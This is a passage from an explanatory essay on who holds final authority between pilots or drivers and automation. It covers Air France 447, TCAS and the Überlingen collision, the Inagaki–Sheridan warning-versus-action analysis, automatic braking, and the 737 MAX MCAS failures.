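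At 2:10:51 the stall warning began, and it sounded for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying applied full power and kept pulling back on his sidestick. The BEA thought he might have believed he was flying too fast, or shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. His colleague briefly took control, but the pilot flying took it back without a word. Airbus sidesticks do not move together, so neither pilot could feel the other's inputs.

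Two features of the design made the stall harder to recognise. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot must pull increasingly hard to hold height as the speed falls, and so feels the stall coming. In an A330 in alternate law, the pilot does not have to do this. Regulators had accepted this because the aircraft had stall protection, but on this flight the protection was no longer active. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle of attack as invalid. Lowering the nose, the correct action, brought the warning back. At least twice, the pilot flying apparently reacted to the warning by pulling back again, which silenced it.

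The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was back at 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone aboard. The left-hand airspeed display had been wrong for only 29 seconds when it first failed, and the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds.

The BEA listed the crew's inappropriate control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the events that led to the crash. It attributed these to a lack of training, the design of the warnings and displays, and the failure of airlines, the manufacturer and the authorities to learn from earlier incidents. Other crews who had lost their airspeed readings had also omitted the procedure for that failure, and had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false. Regulators and Airbus had assumed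 that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, which leaves no fallback when a surprised crew fails to steady it.

### The criminal case, 2019 to 2026

French prosecutors can charge companies with involuntary manslaughter, and Airbus and Air France spent years contesting that charge. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023, finding errors of "imprudence" but no certain causal link with the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for the acquittal but then appealed against it.

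On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum, according to the summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). Its list of faults, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), contains four by Airbus:

- It did not give crews a message naming the origin of the failure, although earlier incidents had involved all three probes.
- It had not introduced a dedicated stall recovery procedure before the accident.
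- It kept the loss of airspeed in the category "major" instead of "hazardous", which deprived EASA of grounds to order better training or ground the aircraft.
- It was slow to inform the airlines about the danger.

The court found that Air France had provided inadequate training and responded poorly to its crews' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009, and that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. It rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors had broken the causal chain. The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them", according to Gulf News' *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*. The French pilots' union welcomed the ruling because it did not blame the pilots, according to SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447*.

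The court and the BEA were answering different questions, since an accident investigation does not assign blame. They also disagreed about whether the aircraft was still recoverable at about 35,000 feet, which matters for the charge. The court relied on experts who said that it was, so a better procedure could have saved it. The BEA wrote that it was doubtless too late by the time the captain returned, at about that height. The court's point about the missing message is better supported, because the BEA had itself listed the absence of a clear display among the factors in the crash.

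Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. In its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus stresses that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. The court reviews questions of law, but if it overturns the ruling there could be another full trial, according to a lawyer for the families cited in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

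### The A320 recall of 2025

Before the crash of flight 447, EASA had examined the icing of Pitot probes and decided not to make airlines replace them. Air France began modifying its aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. In 2025 Airbus and EASA acted much faster on a fault in the A320's flight computers.

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air pitched down by itself, causing 22 minor injuries, according to the official account in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot corrected the movement after four to five seconds. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* records that it probably occurred as one flight computer took over from another. Airbus concluded that the computer, which moves the elevators and ailerons, had malfunctioned. In the worst case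 the same fault could move the elevators far enough to overload the structure, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025). The hard limits are partly meant to prevent such loads.

On 28 November Airbus (2025) told airlines to act immediately. EASA made the instruction binding the same day, and the American regulator followed. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) put the number of affected jets at about 6,000, more than half the global fleet. Most needed only a return to the previous software, which took a few hours, while some older aircraft needed new hardware. Three days later Airbus said fewer than 100 still needed the work.

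No airline or pilot could have found or repaired this fault. As the regulator for the country of design, EASA had the legal power to ground the aircraft, but a paper presented to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, shows that it acted on Airbus's technical assessment. That dependence is also why the Paris court treated the classification of the Pitot failure as a fault. A regulator that relies on the manufacturer's assessment may not use its powers if the manufacturer rates the danger too low.

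Airbus's public statement in November attributed the problem to intense solar radiation, which can corrupt data in any flight computer's memory. When EASA (2026) replaced its emergency order with a more flexible one, it described the problem as a susceptibility that a software update had introduced. The two explanations are compatible, because flight software must be able to tolerate such corruption. Airbus had written the update and airlines had installed it, but pilots had no way of knowing that it had made the controls less safe.

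## Collision avoidance and the case for letting the machine overrule, 2001 to 2012

Unlike Airbus's computers, which can block a pilot's command, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) normally cannot move the controls. It displays and announces an instruction, which the pilot carries out. Yet since 2003, international procedures have given that instruction priority over an air traffic controller's orders. The change followed two encounters, 17 months apart, in each of which one crew followed TCAS and the other followed a controller.

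### How TCAS sends two aircraft in opposite directions

The US Congress required TCAS on airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. About once a second, the equipment sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. The computer then estimates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest:

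$$\tau = \frac{r}{v_c}$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the two aircraft and $v_c$ is their closing speed. Two airliners 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 800 knots have 36 seconds. At cruising altitude, the pilots get a first alert about 48 seconds before the closest point, so that they can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, if the predicted vertical gap is too small, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction about vertical speed such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute".

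To choose between a climb and a descent, the computer predicts the vertical gap each would produce when the two aircraft are closest. It assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then changes vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. It picks the direction with the larger gap, unless that would send one aircraft through the other's altitude and the other direction gives enough separation. It transmits its choice to the other aircraft, whose computer must take the opposite direction. If both computers choose the same direction at the same moment, the one in the aircraft with the higher identification code changes its choice.

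On these assumptions, a pilot in level flight who receives a climb instruction 35 seconds before the closest point gains about 700 feet. If the other pilot descends as instructed, two aircraft that began at the same height pass 1,400 feet apart. If the other pilot stays level, they pass 700 feet apart. The vertical gap can shrink to zero if the other pilot climbs too, so a crew that does the opposite of its instruction is more dangerous than one that ignores it.

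### The near miss in Japan and the collision at Überlingen

On 31 January 2001 Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard, was climbing out of Tokyo. Japan Airlines flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 people aboard, was cruising towards Tokyo at 37,000 feet. According to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, a trainee controller and the trainee's supervisor had forgotten the DC-10. Their conflict alarm came about two and a half minutes late because the 747 was turning. The trainee then used the wrong flight number and gave the 747 a descent order meant for the DC-10.

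The 747's captain had already begun to descend on the controller's instruction when TCAS told him to climb, and he kept descending. He later told investigators that he could see the DC-10, believed the controller knew the whole traffic situation, and feared a stall if he pulled up with the engines at idle. The DC-10's crew followed their own TCAS instruction and also descended. The supervisor took over the radio and ordered flight 957 to descend, but no such flight was in the area. In the last seconds the 747's captain pushed the nose down further and the DC-10's pilot pulled up. The aircraft passed about 130 feet apart vertically, according to SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*. The 747's manoeuvre injured 100 people on board, nine of them seriously.

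On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 of Bashkirian Airlines and a DHL Boeing 757 were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev carried 69 people, most of them children, and the cargo aircraft carried two pilots. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled air traffic there. Its controller, Peter Nielsen, was working two stations alone while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alarm and the main telephone lines, so German controllers who saw the danger could not reach him.

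Nielsen, the controller, noticed the conflict late and ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the climb instruction, but the crew kept following Nielsen's order. Their operating manual treated obedience to controllers as a principal protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Nielsen, unaware of the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

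The two sequences match almost to the second:

| Event | Japan: seconds before passing | Überlingen: seconds before collision |
|---|---|---|
| Controller orders one aircraft to descend | 44 | 43 |
| TCAS instructs that aircraft to climb and the other to descend | 36–37 | 36 |
| TCAS calls for a faster descent by the other aircraft | 22 | 22 |
| TCAS calls for a faster climb by the first aircraft | 5 | 8 |

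The Japanese aircraft met in clear daylight, so their pilots had a chance to dodge each other at the last moment, while the aircraft at Überlingen met in the dark. The software could not resolve either conflict. The version on the Japanese aircraft could not reverse its instructions once the two computers had coordinated them. The newer version at Überlingen could, but not when both aircraft were climbing or descending together within 100 feet of each other. Version 7.1, now mandatory in European airspace, addresses that flaw.

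### A new rule, and convictions at different levels

Before these accidents, the procedures of the UN agency ICAO left pilots free to choose how to resolve a conflict and gave no instruction for cases where TCAS and a controller disagreed. The Japanese commission recommended that TCAS prevail, but its final report came on 12 July 2002, 11 days after the collision at Überlingen. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, as Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* records. Pilots must now "follow the RA [resolution advisory] even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states the same duty.

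Coordination is the best argument for this order of priority. A controller may have a better view of the wider traffic than TCAS, but cannot know at once which directions the two computers have selected. An instruction that is sensible on its own can therefore undo a plan the other crew is already following. European rules also end the controller's responsibility for separating the affected aircraft once a pilot reports a resolution advisory or leaves the assigned path to follow one. The controller thus loses responsibility along with authority, as Flemisch and colleagues' consistency rule requires.

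Courts in Japan and Switzerland held people at different levels responsible. Tokyo's district court acquitted the two Japanese controllers in 2006, but the high court convicted them of professional negligence in 2008. The supervisor received a suspended sentence of 18 months and the trainee one of 12 months. The Japan Times (2010) reported that Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions by four to one in October 2010, although the majority said the controllers should not bear sole responsibility. Both controllers lost their jobs. Mainichi Shimbun's *JAL pilot, 2 controllers face charges over near-miss* (2003) reported that police had also sought charges against the 747's captain for failing to follow TCAS. Prosecutors dropped his case for lack of evidence.

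Nielsen never stood trial. A man whose wife and two children had died at Überlingen killed him in 2004. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent manslaughter and acquitted four others. It gave three of those convicted, all managers, suspended one-year sentences and fined the fourth. The managers could have changed the staffing that left one controller alone at night. The Japanese controllers had made the original error, but their alarm came late and the rules allowed the captain to disregard TCAS. FlightGlobal reported that the international controllers' federation condemned the Japanese judgment and objected to using accident investigators' evidence in court, saying it discourages people from cooperating.

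### How often pilots comply

The rule gave TCAS formal authority, but pilots often do not fly its instructions correctly. The most detailed public figures come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. It examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using 12 months of radar data from before October 2020 for the busiest part of European airspace.

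Their first method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed that TCAS required. By this measure, pilots followed 38 per cent of the advisories and moved in the opposite direction in 34 per cent. The method can be unfair to a pilot who was descending when told to climb, because the aircraft needs time to reverse. A second method allowed for five seconds of reaction time and a realistic acceleration, and gave 55 per cent compliance. After 12 seconds the two methods gave almost the same result, 55 and 54 per cent.

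The pilots' and controllers' federations called the trend alarming in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, citing the figures of 38 and 34 per cent. The 34 per cent figure is probably too high, because Michalski and Drozdowski suspected that their first method overcounted opposite responses. About two-thirds of the advisories were only instructions to level off, often issued when an aircraft was approaching its assigned altitude quickly and separation still existed. But compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 33 per cent by either method. The second method classed about 40 per cent of responses to these instructions as weak, meaning the pilot climbed or descended as instructed but too slowly.

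Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, respondents said they had not followed 15 per cent of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. The captain of flight 907 had given the same reason. But pilots find it hard to judge from the cockpit whether a distant aircraft is climbing or descending, and the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

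One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the instruction. Airbus offers this function on the A320, A330, A350 and A380 because crews sometimes respond too weakly, too strongly or not at all. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested an automatic response in a simulator. Pilots fully complied in 68 per cent of runs overall. The automatic response made full compliance more common, but it greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during climbs through the other aircraft's altitude.

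TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where a descent could be fatal and nearby traffic would cause many needless alarms. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. In 2026 the NTSB objected that legislation fell short of its recommendation because it would require only a study of whether lower limits were feasible.

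### Inagaki and Sheridan's argument

Billings had argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for safety. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, and Thomas Sheridan challenged this as a general principle in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012). They argued that a person should not have final authority in every situation, because people can miss a danger, misunderstand it or understand it too late to act. If a machine detects such a failure but does not act because the person has final authority, it does not prevent the crash.

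Because machines also make mistakes, Inagaki and Sheridan used probabilities to compare a warning with an automatic action. In their first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does not react. If a computer classifies the traffic situation as dangerous, it checks whether the driver is braking. If it detects no braking, it either warns the driver or applies the brakes.

The letters $U$ and $S$ stand for a situation that really is unsafe or safe, and $NA$ means that the driver really is taking no action. The same letters in quotation marks stand for the computer's judgment. A vertical bar means "given that". The values on the right are illustrative and do not come from the paper:

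| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| $P(\text{“U”}\mid U)$ | Chance that the computer recognises a real danger | 0.95 |
| $P(\text{“NA”}\mid NA)$ | Chance that it recognises that the driver is not acting | 0.99 |
| $P(IA\mid \text{warning})$ | Chance that a warned driver initiates an action that prevents the crash | 0.7 |
| $P(\text{“U”}\mid S)$ | Chance that it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one | 0.001 |

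A warning prevents the accident only if three things happen. The computer must recognise the danger, it must notice that the driver is not braking, and the driver must respond in time. If the computer's two judgments fail independently of each other, their probabilities multiply:

$$P_{\text{warning}} = P(\text{“U”}\mid U)\times P(\text{“NA”}\mid NA)\times P(IA\mid \text{warning})$$

Automatic braking does not need the driver's response, so the last factor disappears:

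$$P_{\text{action}} = P(\text{“U”}\mid U)\times P(\text{“NA”}\mid NA)$$

No probability exceeds 1, so with equally good sensors the action always prevents at least as many accidents as the warning. The cost appears when the road is safe and the driver has no reason to brake. The computer then intervenes wrongly with probability

$$P_{\text{false}} = P(\text{“U”}\mid S)\times P(\text{“NA”}\mid NA)$$

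This probability is the same for both designs, but a false warning irritates or distracts the driver, while false braking may cause a collision with the car behind. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss that harm but do not include it in their formulas.

### What a false braking costs

Suppose there are 1,000,000 situations in which a driver is not braking, and 100 of them are dangerous. With the illustrative values, automatic braking prevents 100 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 accidents. Warnings prevent 70 per cent as many, or about 66. In the 999,900 safe situations, the computer intervenes wrongly about 990 times. Automatic braking therefore prevents about 28 more accidents than warnings, but the car brakes unnecessarily about 990 times when it would otherwise have given a false warning.

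Let $h$ be the extra harm of a false braking over a false warning, as a fraction of the harm of one prevented accident. With $N_U$ dangerous and $N_S$ safe situations, action is better if

$$h < \frac{N_U\,P(\text{“U”}\mid U)\,[1-P(IA\mid \text{warning})]}{N_S\,P(\text{“U”}\mid S)}$$

The behaviour check cancels out because it affects correct and false interventions equally. In the example, automatic braking is better than a warning if fewer than about 1 in 35 false brakings (0.0285) cause an equally serious crash. At 1 in 100, braking causes about 10 crashes and prevents 28. At 1 in 20, it causes about 50, so a warning is better.

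The threshold depends on how good the sensors are and how rare the danger is. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.0001, acting is better as long as a false braking does less than about 28 per cent of the harm of an accident. If only 10 of the million situations are dangerous, the threshold falls to about 1 in 350. A machine that rarely makes mistakes can therefore do more harm than good if the danger is much rarer than its mistakes.

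The formulas leave out another advantage of automatic braking over warnings. A warning must come early enough for a person to react, while an automatic system can brake later, with more evidence, which should reduce false alarms. But the formulas also overstate the benefit of braking. In them, braking always prevents the crash once the computer has judged correctly, whereas on a wet road or at high speed it may only make the crash less severe.

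### Forbidding a lane change

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, the driver is about to make a dangerous lane change, having not seen a faster car approaching in the next lane. Here the computer monitors the driver first, for example by counting glances at the side mirror, and checks the traffic once it detects that the driver intends to change lanes. It can warn the driver, impose a soft limit by stiffening the steering wheel, or impose a hard limit by ignoring the driver's steering for a while. Airbus and Boeing had faced the same choice between hard and soft limits.

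Here $A$ means that the driver really intends to change lanes, and $BO$ that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre:

$$P_{\text{warning}} = P(\text{“A”}\mid A)\times P(\text{“U”}\mid U)\times P(BO\mid \text{warning})$$

$$P_{\text{soft}} = P(\text{“A”}\mid A)\times P(\text{“U”}\mid U)\times P(BO\mid \text{soft limit})$$

$$P_{\text{hard}} = P(\text{“A”}\mid A)\times P(\text{“U”}\mid U)$$

Suppose the computer detects 90 per cent of intended lane changes and 95 per cent of dangers, and that 70 per cent of drivers abandon the lane change after a warning and 80 per cent when a soft limit stiffens the wheel. Out of 100 dangerous lane changes, a warning prevents about 60 crashes, a soft limit 68 and a hard limit 86.

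All three designs also interfere with a safe lane change equally often, with probability $P(\text{“A”}\mid A)\times P(\text{“U”}\mid S)$. A driver can ignore a false warning or push through a false soft limit, but a false hard limit blocks the manoeuvre. That hardly matters on an empty motorway, but it could be disastrous if the driver is swerving around a person on the road.

Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Yoshitomo Nagai tested both cases in a driving simulator. Warnings were less effective than automatic action when drivers disregarded them. Drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but they did not fully accept a hard limit that blocked a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so the drivers were not reacting to false alarms. Their paper, *Support by Warning or by Action*, also reports that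 participants accepted interventions as long as the automation could not surprise them.

Inagaki and Sheridan conjectured from this that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, and may resist one that forbids what they want to do. The captain of flight 907 fits the pattern, since TCAS called for a climb after he had committed to a descent. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots complied better when a climb or descent instruction matched the direction the aircraft was already moving. That finding is weaker support, because reversing an aircraft's vertical movement also takes longer.

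Inagaki and Sheridan's compromise is a soft limit, which lets the machine take authority and the driver take it back. It allows some accidents that a hard limit would have prevented. Their formulas do not determine who should be held responsible for a wrong intervention, but Inagaki and Sheridan warn against blaming a person who had formal authority and no time to use it.

### Fighters that pull up by themselves

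Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft is close to a best case for the argument. Before the US Air Force introduced the system on the F-16 in 2014, about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths came from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Some pilots had become disoriented or fixated on a target, and others had fainted because hard turns drain blood from the brain. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so $P(IA\mid \text{warning})$ is zero.

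The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It continuously calculates a recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. When the recovery path is about to come too close to the ground, the computer flies the manoeuvre. The pilot can override it.

The engineers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. They therefore made the system wait until a pilot who was aware of the ground would already have pulled up. This keeps false interventions rare, which matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that disturbed them.

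In 2016 a student pilot fainted over Arizona in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 dived at supersonic speed. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic collision avoidance system began the pull-up, and the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s the Air Force had credited the system with saving more than ten pilots and had also fitted it to the F-35.

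These successes support Inagaki and Sheridan, but conditions in a fighter favour letting the machine overrule the pilot. The ground does not move, the terrain is mapped in advance, and there is seldom another aircraft close behind. A needless pull-up usually does no more than interrupt a manoeuvre.

### Automatic emergency braking

Cars are a harder test because traffic moves unpredictably and another driver may be following closely. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, describes how Japanese regulators at first allowed automatic braking only to reduce the damage of a crash, because they feared that drivers would stop paying attention if a car could prevent crashes by itself. Inagaki doubted that drivers would, because emergency braking acts so rarely that they have little chance to learn to rely on it, and a driver who wrongly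 relied on it would have no time to correct the mistake.

In later crash records, cars that could brake automatically ran into the vehicle ahead less often than cars that only warned the driver. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often than cars with neither system, and cars with both did so 50 per cent less often. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20 and 56 per cent.

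If both kinds of car had equally good sensors, the first pair of figures would imply that warnings are about 54 per cent as effective as automatic braking. Using 0.54 instead of 0.7 in the worked example raises the threshold for a false braking from about 1 in 35 to 1 in 23. The estimate is rough because the cars came from different manufacturers and automatic braking can also strengthen a driver's own weak braking.

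Later systems perform slightly better. In 2025 a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator published results from about 98 million vehicles. Automatic braking had cut rear-end crashes by 46 per cent in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in those of 2021 to 2023. It had cut crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 9 per cent, which suggests that the systems are less able to recognise or avoid them.

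False braking remains the less well measured side of the comparison. In 2024 the American regulator widened an investigation to about three million Hondas after drivers complained that their cars had braked for no apparent reason and alleged dozens of crashes. The rate of false braking cannot be calculated from complaints, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. The regulator's rule of the same year, as issued, would require new cars by September 2029 to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. The rule includes tests for false braking in only two situations, driving over a steel plate and driving between two parked cars.

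## The Boeing 737 MAX: hidden software authority and delegated certification, 2011 to 2026

Inagaki and Sheridan's compromise lets a machine act and lets the person take authority back, but it works only if the person knows what the machine is doing. Boeing installed software on the 737 MAX that could tilt part of the tail without a command from the crew, and did not mention the software in the pilots' manuals. The software acted on false data on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

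### Why an old design needed new software

In 2011 Airbus was selling a version of the A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from 1967. The fullest public account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. Its judgments are harsh, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails.

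The previous 737 model's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches (43 centimetres), so Boeing mounted the MAX's engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. In one certification manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled, although the rules require a smooth response. Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the problem, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack. It operated only with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off.

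A pilot who pulls the column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface to which the elevators are attached. Pilots also adjust the stabiliser, with thumb switches, to relieve the force on the column. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, the elevators cannot compensate. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the motor from tilting the stabiliser nose-down. Boeing disabled that safeguard while MCAS was acting, because MCAS was designed for a turn in which the pilot would already be pulling the column back. Boeing's published philosophy made the pilot the final authority, but this change removed the most instinctive way of overruling the software.

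### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The first version of MCAS could tilt the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only if the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high load factor. Flight tests then showed poor handling near the stall at low speed, where the load factor is normal, so Boeing's engineers removed the load factor condition. They also raised the maximum movement at low speed to 2.5 degrees, because control surfaces have less effect there. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

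The programme's leaders approved the larger movement on 30 March 2016. Hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures for the stronger version. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved it, told the staff he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

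The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. A pilot could stop and reverse it with the thumb switches. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS began again five seconds after the pilot released them. If the pilot reverses $u_i$ degrees after the $i$-th full activation, then after $n$ activations the stabiliser has moved nose-down by

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(2.5-u_i)$$

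A pilot who reverses 1.5 degrees after each activation is 3 degrees out of balance after three activations. In June 2016, after a test flight, a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight the system and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

### How a reaction time replaced a second sensor

Aviation rules require failures with worse consequences to be rarer. A "major" failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one must be rarer than once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within about four seconds, the time given in FAA guidance. MCAS moves the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time and the full 2.5 degrees in ten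 seconds.

By March 2019 Boeing had delivered about 390 of the aircraft. If each flew eight hours a day, the limit for a major failure would have allowed one such failure in the fleet about every 32 days. That rate is acceptable only if almost every crew can handle the failure. Under a more cautious assumption about pilots, the same failure would have counted as catastrophic, and Boeing could not have relied on a single sensor.

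Boeing had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". The finding appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing found no record of having given those documents to the FAA, and the rules did not require it to do so. A single run is not enough to estimate how often pilots would respond slowly, but this one was a reason to test ordinary crews, because a test pilot had done poorly against an earlier, weaker version of MCAS.

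### An aircraft sold as needing little retraining

Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX after only a short course. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million with this one customer.

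MCAS threatened that goal. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". The FAA eventually accepted a computer course that it expected to take about two hours. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator sessions in 2017, Forkner argued against the sessions and talked at least one airline out of the idea. Airlines control their pilots' training, but they had to decide how much was enough without knowing about MCAS, the system their pilots most needed training on.

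More than 80 per cent of the MAX fleet also lacked a working warning that airlines had paid for. The approved design included an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020, but did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash. The manual it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

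### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a rebuilt angle-of-attack sensor to one of Lion Air's MAX aircraft. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down and the two pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening. On his advice the crew disconnected the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for most of the flight. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

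A new crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning. The stall warning shook the captain's column and the airspeed displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. For several minutes the captain reversed each movement with his thumb switches and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Then he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the stabiliser moved further nose-down with each cycle. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

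Indonesia's accident investigators found in KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the faulty sensor was the only source of data for a system that Boeing had not disclosed. They listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019), including poor maintenance and training (Euronews, 2019). The crew had the authority to switch the motor off at any moment, using switches within reach, but nobody had told them about the system that made this necessary.

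### Four and a half months between the crashes

Boeing on 6 November and the FAA on 7 November reminded pilots of an existing procedure, which includes using the cutout switches, for a stabiliser that moves by itself. Neither notice mentioned MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked.

In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a correction, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The estimate covered decades and implied a modest risk in any few months, which may explain why waiting seemed tolerable. FAA leaders defended the decision by saying they lacked the data to justify a grounding.

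Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Soon after takeoff its left angle-of-attack sensor failed, and MCAS ran for nine seconds. The pilots reversed part of the movement, and MCAS then activated a second time. About 35 seconds after the first activation began, they used the cutout switches, as the November notices advised. By then the stabiliser was well out of position, the engines were still at takeoff power and the aircraft was gathering speed. The air pressed so hard on the tail that the pilots could not turn the stabiliser by hand. After more than two minutes they apparently reconnected the motor and made two brief corrections. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into a field, killing all 157 people aboard.

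Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report of 2022. The American and French accident agencies accepted that MCAS played a role but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance, including how they managed engine power. Both points are compatible with the flight data. Of the three crews who faced the failure, only one landed safely, and that crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit who did not have to fly the plane. Sullenberger, the captain who landed on the Hudson, told Congress in 2019 that pilots must be able to handle emergencies, but that designers should not set traps for them.

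China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA followed on 13 March.

### How delegated certification worked

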